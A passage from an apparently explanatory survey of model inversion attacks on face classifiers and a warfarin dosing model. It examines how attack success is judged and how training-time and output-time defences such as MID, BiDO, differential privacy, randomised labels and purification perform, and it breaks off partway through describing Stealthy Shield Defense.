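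In a first check on real photographs from FaceScrub, Gemini answered "yes" for 93.84% of pairs showing the same person and 4.41% of pairs showing different people.

The results for reconstructions were very different from the published ones. When PPA attacked a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, the success rate was 91.39% according to the usual evaluator and 28.37% according to Gemini. The evaluator accepted 94.58% of the images that Gemini accepted, but also 90.09% of those that Gemini rejected. Together these account for the usual figure:

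28.37% × 94.58% + 71.63% × 90.09% = 26.83% + 64.53% = 91.36%

This is within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the reported rate. About 71% of the evaluator's "successes" were therefore images that Gemini marked as not showing the target. The 90.09% is the false-positive rate, the share of failed images that the evaluator accepts. It ranged from 41% to 99% across the undefended set-ups. In this example the evaluator accepted images at almost the same rate whether or not Gemini found a likeness, so its approval was very weak evidence of one.

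Ho and colleagues explain the false positives as adversarial samples, like those that a direct search over pixels produces. The generator makes them look like faces, but they score highly for Alice without looking like her. They also tend to score highly on other models trained for the same task on the same data, and the evaluator is such a model by design.

To support this, they compared failed reconstructions with ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random FaceScrub name. The Inception-v3 evaluator gave the target's name to 89.04% of the failed reconstructions, but the paired name to only 0.94% of the strangers. This shows that the search put features into the images that both models respond to, but not that those features are meaningless to people. Photographs of lookalikes would have been a better control, because a failed reconstruction may slightly resemble the target,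 while a random stranger would do so only by chance.

Part of the gap may also arise because the evaluator and Gemini perform different tasks. The evaluator picks which of 530 people an image resembles most, while Gemini judges whether it shows the same person. A picture can be closer to Alice than to anyone else on the list and still be a poor likeness. *DiffMI* (2025), which describes an attack on face recognition systems, tests the two tasks separately with ten participants. They first judged whether a reconstruction and a photograph showed the same person, then used a reconstruction to pick the target from a pool of candidates. An attacker who wants to find Alice among 200 unlabelled staff photographs only needs a picture good enough for the second task.

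Gemini accepted at least 65% of the reconstructions in all seven undefended set-ups where both the private photographs and the generator's public ones came from the CelebA collection, so the study does not show that inversion is harmless. The label-only attack BREP-MI, also tested on a model trained on CelebA, scored 80.94% with the usual evaluator and 72.91% with Gemini, a much smaller gap than for PPA. The gap was far larger for an IF-GMI attack whose generator was trained on painted portraits. It scored 72.50% with the usual evaluator and 1.56% with Gemini, which is below the rate at which Gemini mistakes two different real people for the same person.

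### An evaluator can also miss a likeness

Smith and colleagues scored every reconstruction with two evaluators, a standard Inception-v3 and an Inception-v3 that had gone through adversarial training. This means training a model on images altered to mislead it, which makes it rely less on faint patterns and more on features that people can see. Both evaluators recognised real photographs from FaceScrub well, with accuracies of 96.9% and 93.3%.

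Their results differed sharply on reconstructions. The table shows results for the same PPA images, reconstructed from two ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub, one with no defence and one that had itself undergone strong adversarial training.

| Measure | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, standard evaluator | 82.3% | 43.0% |
| Success rate, adversarially trained evaluator | 46.3% | 90.1% |
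| Distance in FaceNet's embedding space | 0.806 | 0.849 |

The undefended model leaks about twice as much as the other model when measured with the standard evaluator, but about half as much when measured with the adversarially trained one. The FaceNet distances for the two models are close and slightly favour the standard evaluator's ranking. Two evaluators that are both accurate on real photographs can differ by 47 percentage points on the same reconstructions, so high accuracy on photographs evidently doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will score reconstructions correctly.

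The fall from 82.3% to 46.3% fits Ho and colleagues' account. If many reconstructions from an undefended model succeed because of faint patterns, an evaluator that relies less on such patterns should reject more of them. Gemini accepted even fewer, 30.26%, in the same kind of set-up. But the change depends on the data. On CelebA, the rate for an undefended ResNet-152 rose from 45.9% to 51.8%.

The rise from 43.0% to 90.1% is harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues conclude that the standard evaluator misses visible facial structure and so understates leakage from robust models. That is plausible, but the adversarially trained evaluator resembles the adversarially trained target, just as the standard evaluator resembles an undefended target. In either case, images that exploit quirks shared by the target and evaluator might score well on both. Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluator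 as ground truth, and the 27 set-ups that Ho and colleagues gave to Gemini include no adversarially trained target. Asking people to look at these reconstructions would do much to settle the question.

### How good a judge is Gemini?

Gemini did well on real photographs, but reconstructions are harder to judge, so Ho and colleagues had four people label each of 300 reconstructed images. They kept the 215 on which at least three people agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images people had accepted, but also 22.88% of those they had rejected, about five times its error rate on real photographs of strangers. Leaving out the 85 disputed images probably made Gemini look better than it is, since these were the difficult cases.

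One can estimate how far such errors distort a reported rate. If a judge accepts a share a of the true likenesses and a share b of the rest, then

true rate = (reported rate − b) / (a − b)

Adjusting PPA's 28.37% for Gemini's error rates gives about 27% if those rates are measured on real photographs and about 8% if they are measured on reconstructions. The lower figure is very rough because it rests on about 150 rejected images from ten set-ups. But it suggests that Gemini is more likely to overstate than understate this attack's success, at least if human judgement is the standard.

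The usual evaluator also looks less unreliable when judged against human labels. In another comparison that used these as the reference, its false-positive rate was 43.70%, against 15.13% for Gemini. That is still clearly worse, but well below the 70% to 99% seen in most of the comparison with Gemini.

Gemini was fairly stable in other checks. Its successor, Gemini 2.5, gave 29.08% for the ResNet-18 example. Using different reference photographs changed the result by less than half a point. The wording of the question mattered more, with three versions giving an average of 29.19% and a standard deviation of 3.21 points. Wording affected ChatGPT-5 far more. It refused to answer nearly 80% of the queries until Ho and colleagues removed the references to identity, after which it performed about as well as Gemini.

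A yes-or-no verdict also misses some privacy losses. A reconstruction that gets Alice's face wrong but correctly reveals her approximate age, her ethnicity or a visible medical condition would count as a failed attack. Strangers who compare photographs may also overlook a likeness that her colleagues would notice. FaceScrub and CelebA contain celebrities, whose faces may have appeared many times in Gemini's training data, so it is unclear how well Gemini would judge reconstructions of private individuals.

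### Chance and the number of people attacked

Attacks take a lot of computation, so researchers often test only some of the people a model can recognise. Smith and colleagues targeted 100 people per model. Even with a perfect evaluator, a different 100 people would give a somewhat different result.

Suppose an attack succeeds against 21 people out of 100. This is the rate that Jin and colleagues report for one setting of their defence, though the sample of 100 is only for illustration. The standard error is

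√(0.21 × 0.79 / 100) = 0.041

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 8 percentage points. The true rate could therefore easily be anywhere from 13% to 29%. If a rival defence scored 30% on a different 100 people, the margin for the difference would be about 12 points, too wide to tell which defence was better. Attacking the same people in both tests would usually narrow it.

Low rates are also uncertain. Four successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 10%, and zero successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

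Producing many reconstructions of each person reduces the margin of error less than the total number of pictures suggests, because pictures of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. If the generator can't produce a face like Alice's, most of the pictures of her will fail. With m pictures per person and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the equivalent number of independent pictures is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 100 people with 50 pictures each and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 pictures carry about as much information as 196 independent ones. At a 21% success rate, the margin of error is then nearly 6 points, compared with about 1 point for 5,000 independent pictures.

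These margins of error account only for which people were chosen. Retraining the target model could also change the result, and a larger sample would not correct a biased evaluator.

### Reading a claim about a defence

Evaluator bias may not affect defended and undefended models equally, so it can distort a comparison between them. Ho and colleagues' tests of ResNet-101 models, all trained on FaceScrub and attacked with PPA, show this.

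| Defence | Success rate, usual evaluator | Success rate, Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| Early layers frozen after training on public images (TL-DMI) | 34.17% | 25.09% |
| Some connections between layers removed (RoLSS) | 43.47% | 19.46% |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.56% | 10.54% |

With the usual evaluator, freezing the early layers appears to prevent well over half of the successful attacks, more than removing connections does. With Gemini as the evaluator, freezing prevents only about one in eight, fewer than removing connections does. This 3.6-point drop in attack success is about as large as the variation in Gemini's results when the question was reworded. Ho and colleagues suggest that freezing layers makes the target model less similar to the usual evaluator, so images that mislead the target no longer mislead the evaluator. A defence can therefore lower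 the measured success rate of attacks without making the faces much less recognisable.

Readers of any reported success rate should first check who or what judged the images, and whether that judge learned from the same data as the target model. A result is more convincing if it holds up with a differently trained evaluator and with people who view a sample of the images. For attacks that infer an attribute, readers should check whether the attack outperforms imputation, and by how much on a measure that doesn't reward simply guessing the most common value.

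The conditions of the attack matter just as much. Zhou and colleagues warn that success rates are not comparable across different evaluators, targets, data splits or ways of preparing the images, so the rate against an undefended model in one paper cannot serve as the baseline for a defence tested in another. Readers also need to know how many people were attacked, where the generator's public photographs came from, and whether the researchers adjusted the attack to the defence. Without that adjustment, a low rate may only mean that the attack was badly tuned.

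## Can a model be trained to reveal less about its inputs?

An attacker who holds a model's weights can run the model privately, so the developer has to build any defence against white-box attacks into the weights before releasing them. Some training methods penalise a model for depending too heavily on its inputs. Others change the training labels or the network's layout to mislead the attacker's search. Differentially private training adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, and is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. Nearly all of these methods reduce accuracy to some degree.

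### Penalising mutual information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a model receives one of four equally likely photographs. If it gives each a different answer, the answer carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits about which photograph it was; if it gives all four the same answer, it carries 0 bits. For an input X and a prediction Ŷ, the definition is

I(X; Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | X)

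where H(Ŷ) is the uncertainty about the prediction before anyone sees the input, and H(Ŷ | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, built a defence on this quantity and named it MID. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. MID minimises

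loss + λ · I(X; Ŷ)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A door camera that always names the right one of 200 equally frequent employees reveals log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and no penalty can remove those without causing mistakes. The aim is to remove the surplus, such as the small drop in Alice's probability when she turns her head.

A model can lower the penalty in two ways. It can give the same or very similar answers to different inputs, which reduces H(Ŷ). If the model has some randomness, it can also vary its answer to a single input, which raises H(Ŷ | X).

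Computing mutual information exactly would require the joint distribution of all possible inputs and predictions, so Wang and colleagues used approximations. For a linear dosing formula, which has no randomness, the penalty favours predicted doses that lie closer together. In a decision tree, the penalty changes which question comes next by subtracting λ · H(Ŷ) from each question's usual score.

For a neural network, MID makes one hidden layer random. The network computes a mean and a spread for each number in that layer, draws the number from the corresponding bell curve, and predicts the class from the result, Z. Since the prediction depends on the input only through Z, it cannot contain more information about the input than Z does:

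I(X; Ŷ) ≤ I(X; Z)

MID penalises an estimate of the right-hand side that is, on average, never too low. The estimate measures how far each photograph's bell curve lies from one fixed bell curve. If every photograph produced that fixed curve, the penalty would be zero and Z would contain no information about the photograph. Because MID penalises an upper bound on the mutual information rather than the mutual information itself, it may remove useful information along with the surplus.

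At λ = 0 the penalty disappears. At very large λ, the model with the lowest loss ignores its input, like a dosing formula that gives every patient the same dose. The change between these extremes can be abrupt. In *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022) trained a face classifier with a similar penalty, using a different measure of the dependence between input and output. Its accuracy was about 85% at λ = 5 and about 0.15% at λ = 20. They argue that the two parts of the objective conflict, because a classifier learns by making its output depend on its input.

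In the original tests, MID gave a better trade-off between accuracy and privacy than differential privacy did. Wang and colleagues ran the white-box attack GMI on two face classifiers, one trained with each method and both about 81% accurate. Reconstructions from the differentially private model kept many of the target's features, while those from the MID model looked almost completely different from the target. GMI dates from the same period as MID, and later attacks are much stronger.

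### Penalising dependence in the hidden layers

Peng and colleagues proposed a defence, BiDO, that tries to avoid the conflict by treating inputs and labels separately. It minimises

loss + λₓ · Σ d(X, Zⱼ) − λᵧ · Σ d(Zⱼ, Y)

Here Zⱼ is the jth hidden layer, Y is the correct label and d is a measure of dependence. The first sum penalises the hidden layers' dependence on the input, and the second rewards their dependence on the label so that the network can still tell people apart.

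In the more successful version, d is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). In words, HSIC measures whether inputs that resemble each other also have hidden representations that resemble each other. Its formula is

HSIC(X, Z) = ‖ E[φ(X)ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)] E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ ‖²

The functions φ and ψ turn the input and the hidden representation into long lists of features, and E is an average over the data. The difference inside the bars is a table of covariances, one for each pair of features, and the squared norm is the sum of their squares. With a rich enough choice of features, HSIC is zero only when X and Z are independent.

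In practice nobody has to write out the features. For a batch of N photographs, the estimate is

Tr(KHLH) / (N − 1)²

where K lists how similar each pair of photographs is, L lists how similar their hidden representations are, H subtracts the averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table.

A small example has four photographs: Alice in bright light, Alice in dim light, Bob in bright light and Bob in dim light. To keep the sums simple, two photographs count as similar (1) if the lighting matches and as dissimilar (0) otherwise. If the hidden layer also groups them by lighting, its estimated dependence on the input is 4/9, or 0.44. If it groups them by person, that estimate is 0, while its dependence on the names is 0.44. BiDO favours grouping by person. Real measures of similarity compare all the pixels, which reflect the person as well as the lighting, so a hidden layer that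 distinguishes people always keeps some dependence on the input.

Peng and colleagues tested BiDO on CelebA with KED-MI, a 2021 white-box attack that improves on GMI. Without a defence, the classifier was 86.2% accurate and the attack succeeded 75.9% of the time. MID lowered accuracy to 78.7% and attack success to 69.6%, while BiDO lowered accuracy to 80.4% and attack success to 46.5%. Against another attack, VMI, BiDO lowered attack success only from 36.9% to 30.3%, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 61.1%.

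They also trained models with only one of the two extra terms, and the results cast some doubt on the explanation.

| Training objective | Accuracy | KED-MI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| With the penalty on inputs only | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| With the reward for labels only | 64.7% | 27.5% |
| With both (BiDO) | 76.4% | 31.4% |

The penalty on inputs was meant to provide the privacy, but on its own it made the classifier useless. When Peng and colleagues added it to the reward for labels, accuracy rose by nearly 12 points and attack success rose slightly. They attributed this to overfitting in the model trained with only the reward. Most of the fall in attack success came with the label reward, which was meant to preserve accuracy. Torp and colleagues later found that HSIC does not track how much a model leaks.

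### Other defences, and later tests

Five more training-time defences appear often in comparisons:

- Negative label smoothing (NegLS) trains the model on labels that penalise any confidence in the wrong classes.
- TL-DMI, a form of transfer learning, trains the network on public images first and then uses the private images to adjust only its later layers.
- Trap-MID teaches the model to respond to a hidden trigger pattern, so that the attacker's search finds the trigger instead of the person's features.
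- RoLSS removes the shortcut connections in the last stage of the network, which otherwise help an attacker to calculate useful gradients.
- MIDRE blanks out random patches of the training images, so that the model sees less of each face.

NegLS needs the least change to ordinary training. With three classes, the usual label for the first class is (1, 0, 0). A smoothing factor of −0.3 changes it to (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), and a factor of +0.3 changes it to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) illustrates the effect with points on a plane. The model trained with a negative factor was highly confident almost everywhere, so a simple attack reached its goal after 53 steps, compared with 763 on an ordinary model, but stopped close to the decision boundary and far from any training point. With a positive factor, the attack took 3,113 steps and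 ended much closer to the training data. Developers often use positive smoothing to improve accuracy. On CelebA, it raised accuracy from 87.1% to 95.1%, but it also raised the success rate of the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA) from 81.8% to 92.9%.

Later tests with PPA revise the original claims for MID and BiDO. The table gives results from Torp and colleagues for two networks trained on FaceScrub, ResNet-152 and the smaller ResNet-18. Each cell gives the classifier's accuracy, followed by the attack success rate.

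| Defence | ResNet-152 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% / 88.2% | 95.0% / 90.1% |
| MID | 95.0% / 39.1% | 92.4% / 71.4% |
| BiDO | 92.8% / 78.0% | 88.4% / 53.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% / 19.0% | 90.6% / 24.0% |
| NegLS | 90.6% / 16.0% | 92.9% / 64.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% / 40.1% | 92.8% / 73.5% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% / 47.4% | 95.0% / 85.8% |

Only TL-DMI does well on both networks. NegLS has the lowest attack success rate on the larger network but stops less than a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on the smaller one. The ranking of MID and BiDO relative to each other also reverses between the two networks.

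The results for MID and BiDO also differ between research teams. Struppek and colleagues ran PPA on the same kind of network and the same collection, and it succeeded 92.0% of the time against MID and 45.4% against BiDO, the reverse of the order in the table. Their BiDO model was less accurate than Torp and colleagues' (87.1% compared with 92.8%), which may mean that they used a heavier penalty. A heavier penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because their MID model was also less accurate than Torp and colleagues' but leaked far more. A success rate for either defence therefore means little without the training settings. All of these success rates also come from the usual kind of evaluator, which accepts many faces that people would reject.

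### Adding noise during training

The limit that differential privacy sets has an exact definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Researchers often call ε the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, usually no more than one divided by the number of records. Suppose a result has a 10% chance of occurring when the training set lacks a particular photograph of Alice. If δ is negligible, adding the photograph can raise that chance to at most 11.1% at ε = 0.1 and 27.2% at ε = 1. At ε = 5 the formula sets no limit, because 10% times e^5 (about 148) exceeds 100%.

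DP-SGD achieves this for neural networks by changing how they learn. In ordinary training, the developer repeatedly computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and takes a small step in that direction. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe the private version:

1. Pick a random batch, including each record with probability q.
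2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation C · s to every coordinate, where s is the noise multiplier.
5. Update the weights with the noisy total, and repeat for T steps.
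6. Work out the privacy budget that all the steps have used together.

Clipping ensures that no single record can shift the total by more than C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. For the last step, a rough formula is

ε ≈ q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / s

With q = 0.01, T = 10,000, δ = 0.00001 and s = 1, this gives a budget of about 3.4. Doubling the noise halves the budget. In practice, developers use numerical methods that give tighter values.

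How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on the privacy budget, ε. Hayes and colleagues took a network already trained on public images and used DP-SGD to train its last layer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 61.9% at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100, compared with 93.9% without privacy protection.

### One photograph and one person

The standard guarantee covers one record, and in a face collection a record is usually one photograph. If the company trained on twenty photographs of Alice, the privacy budget for all twenty together is 20ε. Even with ε = 0.1 for each photograph, removing all twenty could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e², about 7.4. With ε = 1 the factor is e²⁰, nearly 500 million, which is no protection. An attacker who wants a class representative needs only what the photographs have in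 common, which the guarantee for a single photograph covers least well.

The company could count all of Alice's photographs as one record and add enough noise to hide her entire contribution, but then the model could hardly learn to recognise her. A model trained without her photographs would name her in a new picture no more often than by chance, which is 0.5% of the time. With a budget of 1, training on her photographs could raise that rate to at most about 1.4%, ignoring δ. Recognising her 90% of the time, or 180 times the chance rate, would require a budget of at least 5.2, because e^5.2 is about 180.

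Attribute inference raises a related problem, because the attacker often relies on a pattern across the whole population. Wang and colleagues compared a real dataset with one in which the sensitive attribute is unrelated to the others, as if someone had shuffled the patients' genes. If an attacker can't tell which dataset produced a model, the model reveals nothing about how the sensitive attribute relates to the others. But the two datasets differ in nearly all of their n records, so the factor in the guarantee grows to e^(nε). They concluded that ε would have to be well below 1/n, which is too small for any useful model. For the 2,644 patients in the warfarin training data, 1/n is about 0.0004.

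The theorem shows that differential privacy alone cannot guarantee protection at larger budgets, but the noise may still stop an attack on a particular model in practice. In the warfarin study it did so at a budget of 1, though with serious drawbacks.

### Privacy budgets and warfarin patients

Fredrikson and colleagues tested privacy budgets (ε) of 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100, with 100 private models at each. They used two older methods rather than DP-SGD. One adds noise to the objective used to fit the dosing formula, and the other creates a noisy synthetic dataset and fits the formula to that. With the first method, the attacker could not accurately predict a patient's VKORC1 genotype at budgets of 1 or less, but this protection soon vanished at larger budgets. The second method leaked significantly more about the genotype at every budget, so ε alone did not determine how much an attacker could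 learn.

The researchers simulated a clinical trial in which each patient started treatment in three ways: on a fixed dose of 10 mg a day, on a dose from the ordinary genetic formula, and on a dose from a private version of that formula. A model of the body's response then predicted how the patient's blood would clot over 90 days, with regular visits to adjust the dose. The researchers used the predicted clotting levels to calculate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

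These risks rose mainly at budgets of 5 or less, reaching as much as 1.26 times their level on the fixed dose. All patients followed the same dosing rules from the eighth day onwards, so the harm came from poor dosing in the first week. The private formulas showed signs of benefit only at budgets of 20 or more, which gave little privacy. No budget in the study both protected the gene and improved on the fixed dose. The fixed dose also reveals nothing about anyone's genes, so a clinic had no reason to prefer a private formula with a budget of 5 or less.

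These were simulations with a small dataset and the methods of 2014. Noise that hides one patient among 2,644 distorts the result much more than noise that hides one among millions, so the figures don't show how much private training would worsen the results of a larger medical study today.

### Limits on reconstructing a record

A privacy budget too large to stop membership inference may still stop an attacker from reconstructing a record, because reconstruction requires much more information. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* formalises this protection as reconstruction robustness. A training method is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack can get within error η of the record the attacker is missing with probability greater than γ. The developer chooses how to measure the error, which for a photograph of a car might count only wrong digits on the licence plate.

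The definition assumes a very strong attacker who knows every other training record, the training method and the probability of each possible value of the missing record. Let κ be the chance of success for an attacker who has this knowledge but never sees the model. For a method with budget ε and δ = 0, the paper proves that

γ ≤ κ · e^ε

If the attacker wants four unknown digits on a licence plate, κ is 1 in 10,000. The limit on the attacker's success is then 0.03% at ε = 1 and 1.5% at ε = 5, and it reaches 100% at about ε = 9.2. In membership inference the attacker chooses between two possibilities, so κ is one half and the limit reaches 100% at about ε = 0.7.

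The result depends on a correct estimate of what the attacker already knows. If the attacker has narrowed the plate down to ten candidates, κ is one tenth, and a budget of 2.3 is enough to remove the limit. A developer who assumed 10,000 possibilities would badly overestimate the protection.

DP-SGD has a δ above zero, and general formulas of this kind give loose limits for it. Hayes and colleagues derived a tighter limit directly from the noise that DP-SGD adds, and built an attack to check it. The attacker sees every noisy gradient from training, subtracts the contributions of the known records, and guesses the candidate whose gradient would best match what is left. With ten candidates, the attack came very close to the theoretical limit, so neither the attack nor the limit could be improved much.

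They then held the budget at ε = 4 and varied the other settings. When each record had a 1% chance of being used in a step, the upper limit on the reconstruction success rate was about 20%, and the attack reached about 15%. When nearly every record was used in every step, the figures were about 35% and 32%. Two developers could therefore both report ε = 4 and offer quite different protection against reconstruction.

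One response is to replace the single number ε with a curve. The curve shows, for each rate of false alarms, the lowest possible rate of missed records for an attacker who tries to tell whether a record was in the training set. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses such curves to derive limits on all three risks in its title for differentially private methods in general.

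*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) instead calculates the smallest average error that an attacker could achieve across a population. Its limits for DP-SGD are still somewhat informative at privacy budgets above 10, although they weaken as the budget grows. Because the limits apply to an average, an attacker may reconstruct some people's records much more accurately than they suggest. They may also underestimate the average error, because the information that DP-SGD leaks is much less useful for reconstruction than the same number of bits chosen for that purpose.

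Some other guarantees cover only unbiased attackers, whose guesses would average out to the true image if the noise were redrawn many times. An attacker who uses a face generator is biased, because the generator pulls every guess towards a typical face. Torp and colleagues argue that assuming an unbiased attacker makes such guarantees practically inapplicable to recent inversion attacks.

The limits for a single record also leave out much of what a class representative reveals. Under the definition of reconstruction robustness, an attacker trying to reconstruct one of Alice's twenty photographs already has the other nineteen, and so knows what she looks like. The limit applies only to what the attacker can still learn about the twentieth.

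## Can the released output be altered instead?

All of these training methods change the model. An operator who keeps the model on a private server can instead alter the answers it sends out. This needs no retraining, and the operator can add it to a service already running, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has the weights. Its main weakness is that an attacker can usually collect many answers and combine them.

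### Rounding the scores or hiding them

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues suggested rounding the confidence scores. If a small change to a picture moves Alice's probability from 0.93 to 0.91 and the service rounds to the nearest 0.1, the attacker sees 0.9 both times and can't tell which picture scored higher.

Rounding hides only small differences, though. The attacker can make bigger changes to the picture, or search for the point where the rounded score drops from 0.9 to 0.8, which is where the true score crosses 0.85. *GAMIN* (2019) describes a black-box attack that uses a surrogate model to train an image generator, and leaves open whether rounding would stop it. Less precise scores might spoil the reconstructions, but they might also soften the surrogate's boundaries and make the generator easier to train.

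Releasing only the predicted class (a hard label) is the extreme case of rounding. It makes recovering the queried input much harder. In *Purifier* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained an inverse model to reconstruct photographs from a FaceScrub classifier's outputs. The mean squared error was 0.0114 with full confidence vectors and 0.0420 with hard labels. An inverse model that receives only the name "Alice Moreau" has to return the same picture for every photograph with that label.

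Releasing only hard labels gives much less protection against an attacker who wants a class representative. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Shield Defense*, ran four attacks on one undefended FaceScrub classifier. Mirror and C2FMI, which use confidence vectors, succeeded 55.2% and 19.6% of the time. BREP-MI and LOKT, which use only hard labels, succeeded 50.6% and 90.2% of the time, so hiding the confidence scores would not have affected the most effective of the four attacks.

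Attribute inference can also work without confidence scores. In the label-only attack from *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, the attacker knows each person's true class and submits that person's record once for every possible value of the sensitive attribute. If the model returns the true class for only one value, the attacker assumes this value is the real one. The attacker then uses these cases to train a second model, which guesses the attribute for everyone else. Rounding the confidence scores or adding noise to them makes no difference, because the attacker never uses them.

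### Releasing random labels

The operator can also make the labels themselves unreliable. Jin and colleagues describe how to apply randomised response, a method survey researchers devised for sensitive questions, to a service that returns hard labels. With probability p the service releases the model's label, and otherwise it releases one of the other labels at random.

Randomised response satisfies differential privacy for the queried input. With K classes, the privacy budget ε for one answer is given by

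e^ε = p(K − 1) / (1 − p)

For a yes-or-no survey question with p = 0.75, the budget is about 1.1. For a door camera with 200 names and p = 0.9, it is about 7.5, which is weak protection. For a budget of 1, the camera could release the model's answer only 1.3% of the time. Budgets add up over repeated queries about the same person.

Random labels do little to hide the direction of the decision boundary from BREP-MI, the attack by Kahla and colleagues that probes a sphere of faces around the current one. Suppose 30% of the probes to the east truly lose Alice's label, and 10% of those to the west. With p = 0.9, one in ten of the probes that should keep her label will appear to lose it. The attacker therefore sees about 37% lost in the east and 19% in the west. The gap shrinks only from 20 percentage points to 18, so the attacker can still tell that it should move west.

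The same holds for the formula that BREP-MI uses to estimate the direction. False losses are equally likely on every side, so on average their contributions cancel, and the expected estimate becomes

(p − (1 − p)/(K − 1)) · ĝ

where ĝ is the estimate the attacker would have obtained from true labels. With many classes the second term almost vanishes. The estimate is then shorter by a factor of about p, but its average direction is unchanged.

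Random labels do make each estimate less reliable. In the east–west example, the attacker needs about 60% more probes to measure the gap equally well. The published version of BREP-MI would also rarely enlarge its sphere, because it does so only when all 32 probes keep Alice's label. Even if every probe lies in her region, the chance of seeing 32 correct labels is 0.9³², or about 3%. An attacker who suspects random labels can instead enlarge the sphere when about nine in ten probes keep the label.

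Ye and colleagues tested random labels against their own attack, which estimates the distance to the boundary from the model's error rate on noisy photographs. The attack still performed reasonably well, possibly because an attacker can correct for a known rate of false labels. If 5% of labels are false, a true error rate of 2.3% looks like about 7.2%. Subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.95 recovers the original figure.

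At p = 0.9, the camera misidentifies about one in ten employees it would otherwise have let in. An attacker can reduce this error by averaging thousands of answers, but an ordinary user receives only one. Jin and colleagues found that randomised response gave a worse trade-off between privacy and accuracy than their own defence, which adds noise to the input.

Randomising answers can work better when the attacker receives each answer only once and so can't average repeated answers. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment on models trained on graphs, such as networks of friendships. The attacker tried to work out who was connected to whom from published explanations of the model's decisions. Applying randomised response to each bit of the explanations made the attack no better than random guessing.

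### Purifying the confidence scores

Some services need to release scores, for example so that a doctor can see how sure a diagnostic model is. Prediction purification still releases scores, but first passes the confidence vector through a second network, the purifier, which removes some of the revealing detail. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) explains that the purifier learns to give different inputs the same or similar outputs. The developers of the original version trained it against an inverse model to remove the details that helped that model most.

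Yang and colleagues built a later version, Purifier, mainly to prevent membership inference. They trained it on the confidence vectors of people outside the target model's training data, so that everyone's scores would look like those of outsiders. Purifier also gives some training records the second most likely label, because attackers can infer who was in the training data when a model is much more accurate on it.

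Purifier raised the error of the inverse model on FaceScrub from 0.0114 to 0.0454, slightly more than hard labels did, and accuracy on new photographs fell only from 77.7% to 77.5%. In another test, an attacker used the outputs of a gender classifier to guess which of five racial categories a person belonged to. Purifier reduced the attacker's accuracy from 31.1% to 20.9%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. The main practical drawback was that answering a query took 18 times as long.

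Purification protects much less against attacks that use only the predicted label. Zhuang and colleagues rebuilt Purifier for a CelebA classifier, although they lacked some details of the original. It cut Mirror's success rate from 18.0% to 3.6%, but BREP-MI's only from 26.8% to 22.8% and LOKT's from 50.2% to 40.2%. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 84.5%, a far bigger loss than Yang and colleagues reported.

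The same limit applies to defences that choose their noise more cleverly but always keep the top label. In *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) make small changes to every confidence vector so that an inverse model trained on them learns the wrong patterns. This preserves the classifier's accuracy exactly, but a label-only attacker receives the same answers as before.

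### Stealthy Shield Defense

Zhuang and colleagues designed Stealthy Shield Defense (SSD) to work against both kinds of black-box attacker. Like the training method MID, it tries to reduce the mutual information between the input X and the prediction Ŷ. But MID's penalty also covers the information that identifies the person, which a door camera cannot do without. SSD instead minimises the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the prediction depends on the input once the true label Y is known. Zhuang and colleagues proved that

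I(X; Ŷ | Y) = I(X; Ŷ) − I(Ŷ; Y)

The subtracted term is what the prediction reveals about the true label, which is the useful information. A camera that always identifies the right employee and gives the same answer to every photograph of that employee scores zero on this measure, although it still reveals who is at the door. Conditioning on the label also fits these attacks, because an attacker reconstructing Alice has already chosen her name as the target and learns from how the answers differ between pictures of her.

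Suppose a two-person classifier gives Alice a probability of 0.98 in bright light and 0.70 in dim light. If the two kinds of photograph are equally common, her average is 0.84, and the answers contain about 0.12 bits of information about the lighting. If the service released 0.84 for both, they would contain none, and it would still name Alice. SSD therefore pulls each confidence vector towards the average vector for a class. For each query, it takes the following steps:

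1. Run the model to get the confidence vector f.
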